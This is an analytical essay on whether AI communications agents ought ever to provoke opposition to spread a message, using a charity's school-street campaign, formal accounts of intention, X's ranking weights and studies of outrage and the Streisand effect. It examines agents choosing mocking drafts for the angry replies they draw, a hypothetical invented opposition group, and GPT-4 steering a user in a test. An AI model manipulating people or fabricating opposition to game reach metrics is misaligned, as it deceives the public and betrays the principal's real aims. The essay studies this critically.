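# Should AI communications agents ever deliberately provoke opposition to spread a message?

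## The question, the agent and three kinds of opposition

A communications agent is an AI system that plans, writes, tests or places public messages on someone's behalf. Companies, charities and political campaigns now use such systems, often with instructions to reach as many people as possible. Opponents can extend that reach, because someone who quotes a post to attack it also shows it to their own followers. A capable agent may therefore discover that annoying people helps spread a message. The question is whether it should ever deliberately provoke opposition for that purpose.

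Advertisers and campaigners had to decide whether to provoke opposition long before AI. But an AI agent can write and test far more versions of a message than a person could, and it may choose one that provokes opposition even if nobody asked for that.

### What a communications agent does

The agent receives a goal, drafts, tests and places messages, reads the results, then revises and repeats. Companies already use agents to plan campaigns, create content and analyse performance, according to *AI agents are reshaping the business of marketing* (Daftari, 2026).

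AI agents can, for example, run ads through tools from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *Introducing Ads CLI* (Holstein, Mayberry and colleagues, 2026) walks through a sample campaign in a command-line tool that agents can operate. The campaign is first given the objective "sales", and the group of ads inside it is given the optimization goal "link clicks". A headline, a picture and some text are then added. The ad stays paused until another command sets it live, after which the agent can check how often people saw it and how often they went on to buy. *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026) describes a connection that also lets outside AI systems run A/B tests, which show different versions of an ad to different parts of an audience and compare the results. *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports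 that Meta is giving its own assistant for advertisers the power to generate creative elements, update targeting and change budgets.

Political campaigns run a similar loop by text message. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate, talk with thousands of potential voters at once and record what each wants, so the campaign can shape its later messages.

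An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The principal decides how much the agent may do alone. Levitan and Patel, for example, describe rules that let an agent read an account's results but not change its budgets or ads. The principal may also have to answer for what the software writes. Under Meta's terms of October 30, 2026, advertisers alone are responsible for the edits Meta's AI makes to their ads, according to Rijo's *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (2026).

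Reach is the number of people who see a message. Engagement is measurable reaction to it, such as likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Earned media is coverage and sharing that the sender did not pay for, whether friendly or hostile. A principal rarely wants any of these for its own sake, but as a means to something else, such as sales for a shop or a change in the world for a charity. But software can count reach the same day, so reach is often just a proxy objective, a measurable substitute for the real aim. For example, Meta's developer documentation includes a sample called "My Reach Ad Set", whose optimization goal is REACH.

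Oguz Acar, a professor of marketing at King's College London, told Daftari that an agent can do very well on the metrics it receives and still damage the outcomes its users care about. He also cited an experiment in which teams working with AI agents made 50 percent more advertisements per worker, but their campaigns did not perform significantly better overall. Public relations practitioners recognize this problem. AMEC, their measurement association, first issued its Barcelona Principles in 2010, and the latest edition asks practitioners to report outcomes and impact as well as outputs, according to AMEC's *Barcelona Principles 4.0 Launch Presentation* (2025). Influence's *How Barcelona 4.0 puts strategy at the heart of PR measurement* (2025) makes a similar point about press coverage: "Clippings are not currency." AI companies have built little into their models to enforce this distinction,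 since, as *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) notes, their guardrails do not restrict optimizing a model for engagement.

Content that exploits the gap is commonly called rage bait. Oxford University Press' *The Oxford Word of the Year 2025 is rage bait* (2025) defines it as online content "deliberately designed to elicit anger or outrage", typically to increase traffic or engagement. Use of the term had tripled in twelve months. Its first known online use, on the discussion network Usenet in 2002, referred to a driver's reaction to another driver flashing their lights to get past.

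In Stanford University's *Why we can't stop clicking on rage bait*, the communication scholar Angèle Christin says rage bait usually involves someone saying or doing something outrageous with complete confidence and no nuance. She finds it mostly among creators whom platforms pay by the view, for whom a hostile comment is worth as much as a kind one. A charity, however, may later need the support of those hostile commenters, or at least need them not to oppose it at a council meeting.

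Oxford's definition is a good start, but it leaves open whether the sender must aim to anger people. A sender can carefully design a message, knowing it will anger people, but send it for a different reason. The definition also covers both true and false content.

### Four drafts for a school street

Suppose a small charity wants the council to close Mill Lane, the street outside a primary school, to cars for half an hour each morning and afternoon. The charity asks an agent to reach as many people in the town as possible before the council votes. The agent produces four drafts.

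- **Draft A** states the case plainly: "We are asking the council to close Mill Lane to cars at the start and end of the school day. Here is the plan, and here is how to comment on it."
- **Draft B** opens with "Half the cars on Mill Lane at 8.45 have come less than a mile" and then sets out the plan. The charity has surveyed the drivers and the figure is right. Drivers will dispute it all the same.
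- **Draft C** reads: "Spare a thought for the brave drivers of Mill Lane, who may soon have to walk two hundred metres." The agent has chosen the line so that drivers will reply.
- **Draft D** comes with an angry association, Mill Lane Drivers United, which does not exist. The agent would write its posts and the charity would answer them in public.

Foreseen opposition is opposition that the sender expects but does not need, because the message would serve its purpose without it. Draft B draws this kind of opposition, and Draft A draws a little of it too, since some drivers will object to the closure however politely anyone proposes it.

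Provoked opposition is real opposition that the sender sets out to cause because the reaction will spread the message. The drivers who answer Draft C are real people who are actually irritated. The agent's plan depends on them replying where other people can see.

Fabricated opposition is opposition that the sender invents, impersonates or secretly organises. Draft D is a clear example. Real people can take part without knowing that the opposition is fabricated, as protesters in Houston did in 2016 when Russian operators secretly called on both sides to protest. Manufactured conflict includes both provoked and fabricated opposition.

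How angry people get is a poor guide to which kind of opposition is present. Draft B could easily upset more drivers than Draft C, because an accurate remark about short trips may sting more than a weak joke. The two drafts differ in the reason for choosing them.

Truth is a separate matter. If Draft C's joke were replaced with "Drivers injured four children on Mill Lane last year", when the true number is zero, drivers would rush to correct it, and each correction would carry the claim and the campaign's name to more people. This is false bait, a false or misleading claim made so that opponents will spread it by correcting it. If the charity had simply misread the accident figures, the same sentence would be a mistake, not bait. Draft C as it stands contains nothing false, as the walk may well be two hundred metres. A rule that required every sentence to be true would therefore stop false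 bait but allow the mockery. It might even allow much of Draft D, whose posts could consist entirely of accurate statements about parking, published under the names of people who do not exist.

### The no-objection question

One question sorts most cases: would the sender still choose this version if nobody were going to object?

Suppose the charity's agent scores each draft by its value to the campaign, and separately records the value that angry replies add.

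| | Worth if nobody objects | Added by angry replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Draft B | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Draft C | 6 | 12 | 18 |

An agent that picks the draft with the highest total sends Draft C. Without the angry replies, Draft C would come last, so the agent chose it because of them. If the charity rules out Draft C, the agent sends Draft B, which beats Draft A by 15 to 11. Draft B would still win by 12 to 10 if every driver in town stayed silent, so the agent foresees the opposition to Draft B but doesn't choose it for that reason.

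In this question, "nobody objects" means that nobody objects to this message, even if people already disagree about the issue. Otherwise every rebuttal would fail, since a reply to the drivers' complaints is pointless in a town where drivers have none. The question can also raise a false alarm. If the charity posts "Tell us what is wrong with this plan", the post achieves nothing unless somebody objects, but the charity wants the objections for their content, not for publicity. A failed answer is therefore a reason to ask what the objections are for. The question can also miss Draft D, because a charity that expects no real opposition has more reason to invent some. Fabricated opposition can be identified by checking who wrote the objection.

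*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal test similar to the no-objection question. Under its first definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed. In the paper's example, Alice waters her plants in order to make them grow, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. The no-objection question removes the anger from every draft, whereas this definition adds the anger to a rival draft. If Draft A were given the 12 points of angry replies that Draft C would have earned, its score would rise to 22, above Draft C's 18. The agent would then have no reason to mock anyone, which means that it chose the mockery for the sake of the anger.

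### Hard cases

Senders often have several reasons at once. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, wants to look good to her friends and likes the tax deduction. None of these reasons would have been enough alone. She also gets a newsletter for signing up. Their refined definition counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a smallest set of outcomes that, if all were guaranteed, would make the alternative just as good. By this definition, Alice intends to get the tax deduction but not the newsletter.

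Under the refined definition, if the charity counts angry replies as a gain at all, it partly intended the ones Draft B would get, even though its figure about short trips is accurate and relevant. If Draft A got the same 3 points from angry replies as Draft B, it would score 13, short of 15. It would also score 13 if it had Draft B's persuasive worth but kept its own replies. It reaches 15 only with both changes.

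The no-objection question is more lenient, and I​t should be.

Here, a sender counts as deliberately provoking opposition only if they needed it to spread their message. A campaigner who states a relevant fact, expecting a fight and looking forward to it, doesn't count because they would have stated the fact anyway. A stricter definition that included everyone who welcomes opposition would class many honest campaigners as provocateurs. The makers of Friend, an AI companion worn as a pendant, do count because they arranged for opposition by leaving white space on their New York subway posters for people to scrawl on.

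Leniency opens a loophole. An agent could add the joke about brave drivers to the end of Draft B, and the combined draft might still beat Draft A even if nobody objected, because of the survey figure. Comparing each draft with the nearest version that lacks the provoking part closes the loophole. If the joke improves the draft only through the replies it draws, the opposition to the joke is provoked, whatever else the draft contains.

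Satire often passes this comparison. A cartoon of a car in school uniform, queuing at the classroom door, may amuse parents and make its point even if no driver comments. A spoof petition to ban walking is also a joke at someone's expense, but if the charity posts it so that it can publish the angry responses of people who took it seriously, it has no point without those responses.

Sometimes the same row will break out whatever the sender does. If Mill Lane's drivers will be equally furious at Drafts A, B and C, then choosing Draft C does not cause their fury. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same under every policy open to it. They present this as a repair to an earlier definition in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), under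 which an agent could intend things it had no power to influence.

### Intending an effect and foreseeing it

An old distinction in ethics, the doctrine of double effect, underlies all of this. It holds that a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard pair of cases. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, while a tactical bomber hits a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Both may kill the same number of people, but only the terror bomber's plan depends on the deaths. Draft C resembles the terror bomber's plan, on a much smaller scale, because it relies on the drivers' anger to spread. Draft B persuades parents with a survey figure, and the anger is a side effect.

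The same entry stresses that even when a harm is foreseen but not intended, the good must be large enough to justify it, and the person must try to keep it small. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), which restates the doctrine for autonomous machines, also requires that the benefit significantly outweigh the harm.

A charity that sends Draft C might say that it wanted replies, not anger, and that cheerful replies would have served just as well. This defence raises what philosophers call the problem of closeness. If the means are described narrowly enough, almost any harm can be called a side effect. Warren Quinn's answer, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to ask whether the sender deliberately involves people in something to further a purpose through their involvement, and harms them in doing so. The harm itself need not serve that purpose. By this test,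 Draft C uses the drivers even if the charity would have been content with good-humoured replies.

Onlookers are unreliable judges of whether a sender meant to provoke. Joshua Knobe found in experiments that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, so drivers will tend to see provocation in Draft B and parents will tend to miss it in Draft C. This is a good reason to ask what the sender would have chosen under other conditions and to give less weight to how deliberate the provocation looks.

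Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, explains that the law also treats a side effect as intended, "obliquely", if it was extremely likely. Someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance intends the passengers' deaths in this sense, even if the deaths don't help the claim. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) warns that a narrow definition lets unacceptable outcomes pass as side effects. That worry is fair in the bomb case, but the oblique standard would be far too broad for speech, because any clear statement on a disputed subject is almost certain to draw objections. Draft B, and perhaps Draft A, would count as provocation under that standard.

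### Whether an optimizing system can intend anything

Suppose the agent doesn't set out to provoke anyone. It writes fifty drafts, shows each to a small sample of people and sends the one they share most, which mocks drivers. The procedure uses only the texts and their share counts, so nothing in it represents anger.

Several writers doubt that words like "intend" apply to language models. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that these models cannot have communicative intentions, even the implicit kind that ordinary speakers have but cannot describe. It also cites Mandelkern and Linzen, who see no clear argument either way on whether models can have "lightweight" intentions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes researchers for describing models in terms of beliefs and goals that their findings do not support. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language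 Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence of genuine intentionality in these models.

Ward and colleagues try to avoid the dispute by defining intention in two ways. The subjective definition depends on the agent's own model of the world. In their example, Louis sets out to kill his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Under the behavioural definition, a system intended an outcome if it acts differently when an observer guarantees that outcome in advance, so the test needs no access to the system's beliefs. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree for a system that makes the best available choice under every change to its surroundings and departs from its usual choice only for a strict gain.

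The two readings classify the ranking procedure differently. The procedure has no model in which drivers get angry, so it cannot subjectively intend to anger them. Yet a different draft would win if the charity removed angry shares from the scores. The behavioural reading is better for classifying the message, because otherwise a principal could escape the charge of provocation by using a cruder tool, even though the drivers would get the same mockery. On this reading, an agent "sets out to cause" opposition when its selection depends on that opposition, and the no-objection question applies to the ranking procedure as it would to a person.

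A charity's blame depends on how it handles the winning draft. If it reads the draft, sees why it won and approves it, the charity has the intention that the ranking lacks. Letting the draft go out unread looks careless and is comparable to recklessness, which Ashton places below direct and oblique intent.

The behavioural definition gives sensible results on real models. Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple, and stopped once the user mentioned a banana. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the user towards "monkey". The definition therefore covers means as well as ends, including opposition provoked to spread a message.

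In another of their trials, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken at face value, the change implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user about explosives. The paper gives two readings and does not choose between them. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the added sentence named C-4, in which case it did not intend to teach anyone about explosives. Or it may have known all along, and the added sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, in which case it may have intended to teach the user after all. The same problem can arise on Mill Lane. An agent that learns that no driver will object may write a gentler draft because it no longer needs the anger, or because the instructions now describe a different town.

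## Why hostile reactions spread a message

When the charity posts one of its drafts, software decides who sees it. Most large social platforms rank posts by predicted engagement. A model estimates how likely each reader is to like, share, reply to or otherwise engage with each post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals near the top of the reader's feed.

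Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply has a weight of 10, and nothing else counts. Draft A states the case for closing Mill Lane plainly, and Draft C is the joke about brave drivers. For the average reader in the town, the scores might look like this:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 0.05 | 0.005 | (1 × 0.05) + (10 × 0.005) = 0.10 |
| Draft C | 0.03 | 0.04 | (1 × 0.03) + (10 × 0.04) = 0.43 |

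Fewer people like the joke, but it scores more than four times as high, and replies supply 0.40 of its 0.43. Nothing in the formula concerns tone. "Shame on you" and "count me in" are both replies. (The score only settles the order of posts, so four times the score doesn't mean four times the readers.)

The model also uses replies to identify which readers respond to this sort of post, and shows those readers more posts like it.

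### What the platforms disclose

X, formerly Twitter, discloses the most. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), it is the only major social network to publish parts of its recommendation code, though researchers found its January release of little use for understanding the feed. In August 2026 X added the weights themselves, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* relates. Social Media Today lists the main ones:

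| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sharing by private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

A reply therefore had ten times the weight of a like, the same ratio as in the invented example. The gap was wider in the code that the company released in 2023, where a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5, or 27 to 1, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. It may since have narrowed again. According to Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by December 4, 2026.

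JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code, explains that the weights multiply the model's predictions for one particular viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has already had. Many people misread the weights, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels out 468 likes. Rare actions also need large weights to make any difference to the total. Likewise, a hundred angry replies do not add 500 points to Draft C and help it only by changing the model's predictions of what other readers will do.

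The negative weights could still erase the joke's advantage. With X's August weights and the same probabilities as before, Draft A scores 0.05 and Draft C 0.215, a lead of 0.165. If a reader would never report Draft A, a 1 in 1,400 chance of reporting Draft C would erase that lead. So would a 1 in 260 chance of tapping "not interested." Social Media Today calls divisive posting "a risky bet" for this reason, but notes that the penalty applies mainly to the viewer whose reaction X has predicted. X can therefore hide the joke from a driver it expects to report it and still show it to one it expects to argue.

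Outsiders know much less about other platforms, and some of what they know comes from leaks. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 report that TikTok predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (2021), drawing on internal Facebook documents, reported that from 2017 Facebook gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Facebook later cut the weight of the angry face to zero.

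### Whether ranking makes a feed angrier

Feeds might be angrier because the ranking gives replies a heavy weight, or because people follow angry accounts. Milli and colleagues designed an audit to separate the two explanations and ran it on Twitter in February 2023, before the company became X.

The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, judging what emotions each author expressed, what emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them similar tweets. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other political side.

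The results below show how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings vary. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the author's opponents | not asked | +0.24 |
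| Reader's opinion of the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Both sets of tweets went to the same people, so differences between users cannot explain the gap. The ranking selected angrier tweets. But anger was already common among the accounts people had chosen to follow. In the chronological feed, 52 percent of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 62 percent in the ranked feed. Hostility to the other side was 38 percent in the chronological feed and 46 percent in the ranked one.

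Readers of the ranked feed reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the feed to leave people happier and less angry because platforms test their algorithms partly by whether users come back.

The last row of the table matters most for a sender. People liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, but liked the political ones less. Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets that each person had rated most worth seeing, out of about twenty. It contained less anger and less hostility between the parties. Most of the improvement, however, came from dropping tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the reader's own side fell while hostility towards opponents did not. People were apparently happy to keep insults aimed at their opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets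 by choosing the less hostile one, the feed satisfied people just as well and contained much less divisive material. A platform choosing among thousands of tweets per person, rather than twenty, might do better, or run into problems that the simulation could not show.

A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up their own feeds by choosing which values they wanted posts to express. The resulting order of posts did not correlate with the order in their engagement-based feeds.

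### Why replies are different from likes

Milli and colleagues measured what the ranking selected, but not which reactions had trained it to make those selections. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked at this more closely, using 715 American X users recruited in September and October 2024. Each installed an extension that collected their "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts they have chosen, and their "For You" feed, which the algorithm ranks. Participants also filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and a language model labelled the values that each post expressed.

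The researchers then correlated each person's values with those in the posts. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relation and −1 means a perfect mismatch.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | about the same | about the same | 0.30 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 | −0.15 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 | |
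| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 | |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 | |

So people followed, liked and reposted what they agreed with, but the algorithm promoted other posts. Replies are probably the reason. They made up only 6.8 percent of engagement and had by far the weakest connection to people's values, but X weighted them heavily. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they dislike, the algorithm counts the replies as interest, and it promotes more such posts. Republicans may avoid most of this because posts that match their values are more common on X. In a second, preregistered study, the promoted posts matched Republicans' values very slightly (0.04) and again conflicted with Democrats' values (−0.20).

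The evidence for the loop is thin. The study was observational, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Their data on personal engagement contain 961 events from 149 people, so a reply share of 6.8 percent would mean only about 65 replies. They also measured values rather than anger, and a person can reply politely to a post that celebrates tradition. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That goes further than the paper, in which likes and reposts were far more numerous than replies and showed the opposite pattern.

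Better support for the loop came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. After the study appeared, he wrote that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest source of rage bait, and that X knew "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes the post. According to Bier, X changed the predictor in July 2026 and rage bait fell by an order of magnitude.

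The change gave more weight to replies to friends' posts and did not involve detecting anger. Bier called it a 15x boost, but in the code that JOPR examined, it is a bonus of 15 added to the usual reply weight of 5, making 20, for original posts by people who follow each other. Suppose a friend posts a holiday photograph, with a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. Its score used to be 0.075 and is now 0.225. Draft C would reach the same reader as a stranger's post, which X multiplies by 0.75, so its score drops from 0.215 to about 0.16. The photograph used to rank below the joke and now ranks above it.

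### Why a row is worth money

Editors favoured conflict long before feeds did. *What is News?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2017), a study of what British newspapers publish, lists conflict among its news values, the qualities that get a story chosen. The category covers arguments and splits as well as strikes and wars. Conflict is also easy to report. A plan to close Mill Lane gives the local paper one story. If drivers take offence at Draft C, a reporter can get a quote from each side by telephone, and the charity's response will make another story.

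For the sender, this coverage replaces advertising. If it costs £6 to show an advert to a thousand people, a row that puts the charity's name in front of 50,000 saves £300. At the same price, 50 million views save a national brand £300,000. These sums overstate the row's value, because they assume that the sender would have paid to reach those particular people with that particular message, and a newspaper may well print the joke and leave out the plan. AMEC's Barcelona Principles have always rejected this way of valuing publicity.

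Publishers have also tested what makes people click. The best-known evidence is from Upworthy, an American site that showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed about 105,000 of these variations, which visitors had seen 370 million times and clicked 5.7 million times. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and positive words lowered it. The effect is small. At Upworthy's average click rate, one more negative word would raise clicks from roughly 154 to 158 per 10,000 views.

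The researchers also analysed emotions separately and found that sad words raised the click rate, fearful ones lowered it, and angry ones made no clear difference. The experiments therefore help explain why "Children at risk on Mill Lane" might do better than "A safer Mill Lane", but they give little support to Draft C. Clicks are also private, unlike the replies that Draft C depends on.

Creators have the most direct interest in online arguments. When X began sharing revenue in 2023, it paid them for adverts among the replies to their posts, so arguments in the replies earned them money. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company now uses its AI system, Grok, to remove accounts from the revenue-sharing programme if they solicit engagement. These payments matter even to a charity that earns nothing from its posts, because creators who depend on engagement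 have a reason to share Draft C and attack it, whatever they think about parking.

### When hostility fails to carry a message

Platforms can change their rules at any time, and X has been doing so every few weeks. According to Mick, X now labels posts that appear to push people to reply, and X says that predicted replies no longer count towards a labelled post's rank. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick could not confirm that the penalty was live. X also keeps posts it labels as insults out of the "For You" feeds of people who don't follow the author. If predicted replies didn't count, Draft C would score 0.03 in the first example and lose to Draft A, even if Draft A kept only its likes. The joke might escape both labels, since it neither asks for replies nor contains an obvious insult. But if an agent learns that mockery works, a rule change could make that lesson wrong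 within months.

A provocation can also draw no reaction, and then there is nothing to spread it. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that Twitter showed tweets with no likes about 88 percent less than a neutral feed would have. Some of those tweets surely had no likes because so few people saw them, so the figure overstates how much being dull reduces a tweet's reach.

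Then there is the matter of who sees the post. A feed makes a separate prediction for each reader, and the people most likely to reply to Draft C are the ones it mocks. Suppose that half the readers in the first example are parents who support the closure and half are drivers who oppose it. The averages from that example could then break down like this:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
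|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A, parents | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.12 |
| Draft C, parents | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.11 |
| Draft A, drivers | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| Draft C, drivers | 0.01 | 0.074 | 0.75 |

Draft C's whole advantage comes from the drivers, since the plain statement ranks slightly higher among parents. Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern on Twitter in 2023, where posts from the other political side made up 16 percent of the political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 11 percent in the chronological one.

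The drivers who see Draft C can write to the council too. The charity might still gain if the drivers' followers include undecided neighbours, or if almost nobody in the town had heard of the plan. To find out, the charity would have to count the supportive letters, which arrive weeks later, if at all.

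## When attempts at suppression draw attention

Angry drivers might spread the charity's message, and so might anyone who tries to suppress it. If the council threatened to sue over a post, or a platform deleted it, the news might reach more people than the post would have. An increase in attention caused by an attempt at suppression is called the Streisand effect.

In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued the photographer Kenneth Adelman for $50 million because his online collection of more than 12,000 pictures of the California coast included one of her house. Jansen and Martin (2015) report in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* that the picture had been downloaded six times before the lawsuit, twice by her lawyers. In the month after the news broke, there were more than 420,000 downloads. The court dismissed the case. According to the Wordorigins entry *Streisand effect*, Streisand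 has since written that she only wanted her name taken off the site.

Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, coined the term "Streisand effect" in January 2005. Word Histories' *meaning and origin of the term ‘Streisand effect’* (2019) quotes his post, which was about an airport authority's legal demand that a website of urinal photographs not mention the airport's name.

### Why suppression can backfire

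Trying to suppress something can draw attention to it, partly because censorship makes a good story even when the material is dull. In 2012 a Scottish council banned nine-year-old Martha Payne from photographing her school lunches for her blog. The blog was already popular, but the national media then covered the ban, and the council soon lifted it.

Suppressing material also suggests to people that it matters. In 2009 the commodity trader Trafigura obtained an injunction that stopped the British press from reporting a parliamentary question about the dumping of toxic waste. The Guardian printed only that a court had stopped it from reporting a question in Parliament. The injunction prompted Twitter users to investigate, and overnight they identified the question and the company.

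People also dislike seeing the strong silence the weak. Phillip Bonaffini had accused an American hospital of giving his wife a fatal infection, and the hospital sued him after a newspaper quoted him in a story about hospital infections. He had apparently broken a confidentiality agreement, so the hospital may have had a legal case, but it dropped the suit within days of the bad publicity.

A good story attracts people who want to hear about the row, suspicion attracts people who want to read the material, and unfairness attracts allies for the sender. The charity mostly needs people to read its plan. If the council tried to hide accident figures for Mill Lane, residents would look for them. If it threatened the charity for using the council's crest, the local paper might well run the story, but readers could follow it without reading the plan.

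### How censors avoid a backlash

Whether suppression backfires depends partly on how the censor goes about it. Jansen and Martin list five tactics that powerful people use to reduce outrage, and a counter to each. On Mill Lane they might look like this:

| Tactic | What the council might do | What the charity could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cover up the action | Ask the platform privately to remove the post | Publish the request |
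| Devalue the target | Call the charity a handful of cranks | Ask the head teacher to vouch for it |
| Reinterpret events | Call the removal a data protection matter | Explain why it was censorship |
| Use official channels | Invite the charity to lodge an appeal | Campaign in public instead of waiting |
| Intimidate or reward | Threaten legal costs, or offer a grant | Refuse to be scared or bought off |

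Streisand could use few of these tactics. Her lawsuit was public, she made no effort to discredit Adelman, and the $50 million claim looked excessive once people heard about it. Governments are better placed to use them. For about 15 years, American officials denied that the CIA had plotted with the mafia to kill Fidel Castro, and they called reporters who pursued the story a lunatic fringe. By the time a Senate investigation confirmed the plot in 1975, the public was tired of being outraged.

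An even quieter option for platforms is to leave a post up but show it to fewer people. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) found evidence that when YouTube stopped recommending certain harmful and misleading videos, people shared them less on other sites too. Deleting the same videos might have let their makers claim censorship and rally their followers.

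### What researchers have measured

Nabi's *R̶e̶s̶i̶s̶t̶a̶n̶c̶e̶ censorship is futile* is an early attempt to measure the effect of state censorship, covering blocking in Pakistan and Turkey between 2008 and 2014. In Pakistan, Google searches for the film "Fitna" spiked after the government blocked YouTube over it. In Turkey, searches for an account that leaked recordings of the prime minister peaked when the government blocked SoundCloud, one of the sites that carried them. Daily views of one leaked recording on YouTube also jumped around the time of a block. But a corruption scandal like this one attracts attention anyway, and Nabi had no similar scandal without a block for comparison. In two further cases, the upload and the block fell in the same week, so Nabi could not tell which had caused the interest.

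YouTube stayed among the most visited sites in both countries, and Nabi also argues from this that blocking did not affect its popularity. But it ranked lower when it was blocked. In Pakistan, YouTube was fourth in 2011 and between ninth and eleventh after the ban of September 2012. In Turkey, it ranked between fifth and eighth during the long ban that ended in 2010, and third in the years after it. Many people got round the blocks, but some apparently stopped visiting the site.

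Better evidence comes from China, which suddenly blocked Instagram on September 29, 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. In a sample of posts tagged with locations in mainland China, the number of daily Instagram users fell from 6,368 to 3,376. But those who stayed needed a VPN, software that routes a connection through another country, and VPNs also gave them access to other blocked sites. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth in China's iPhone download chart in a day. New Twitter accounts in China jumped by more than 600 percent, and views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, many about politics, rose by about 160,000 in a day.

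Researchers call this a gateway effect. It differs from the Streisand effect because people wanted to keep up a habit, not find what the government had just blocked. The extra attention went to other material, so a sender hoping to benefit from a ban would have gained nothing.

The most careful test of the Streisand effect is *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025), which uses lending records from 38 states for January 2021 to June 2022. It compares loans of the 25 books that school districts and public libraries had banned most often with loans of 349 other books that had been about as popular. After the first ban, loans of the banned books rose by 12 percent relative to the others. They rose by about 11 percent even in states with no bans, where readers could only have heard about the bans from elsewhere.

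The same study had records for 468 banned books, and bans made no detectable difference for the 443 outside the top 25. Most of those 443 had only been removed in batches of eight or more, so any publicity was split among many books. Even within the top 25, the gain went to books by lesser-known authors and books that people discussed widely on Twitter. Bans seem to have helped books mainly by making people aware of them.

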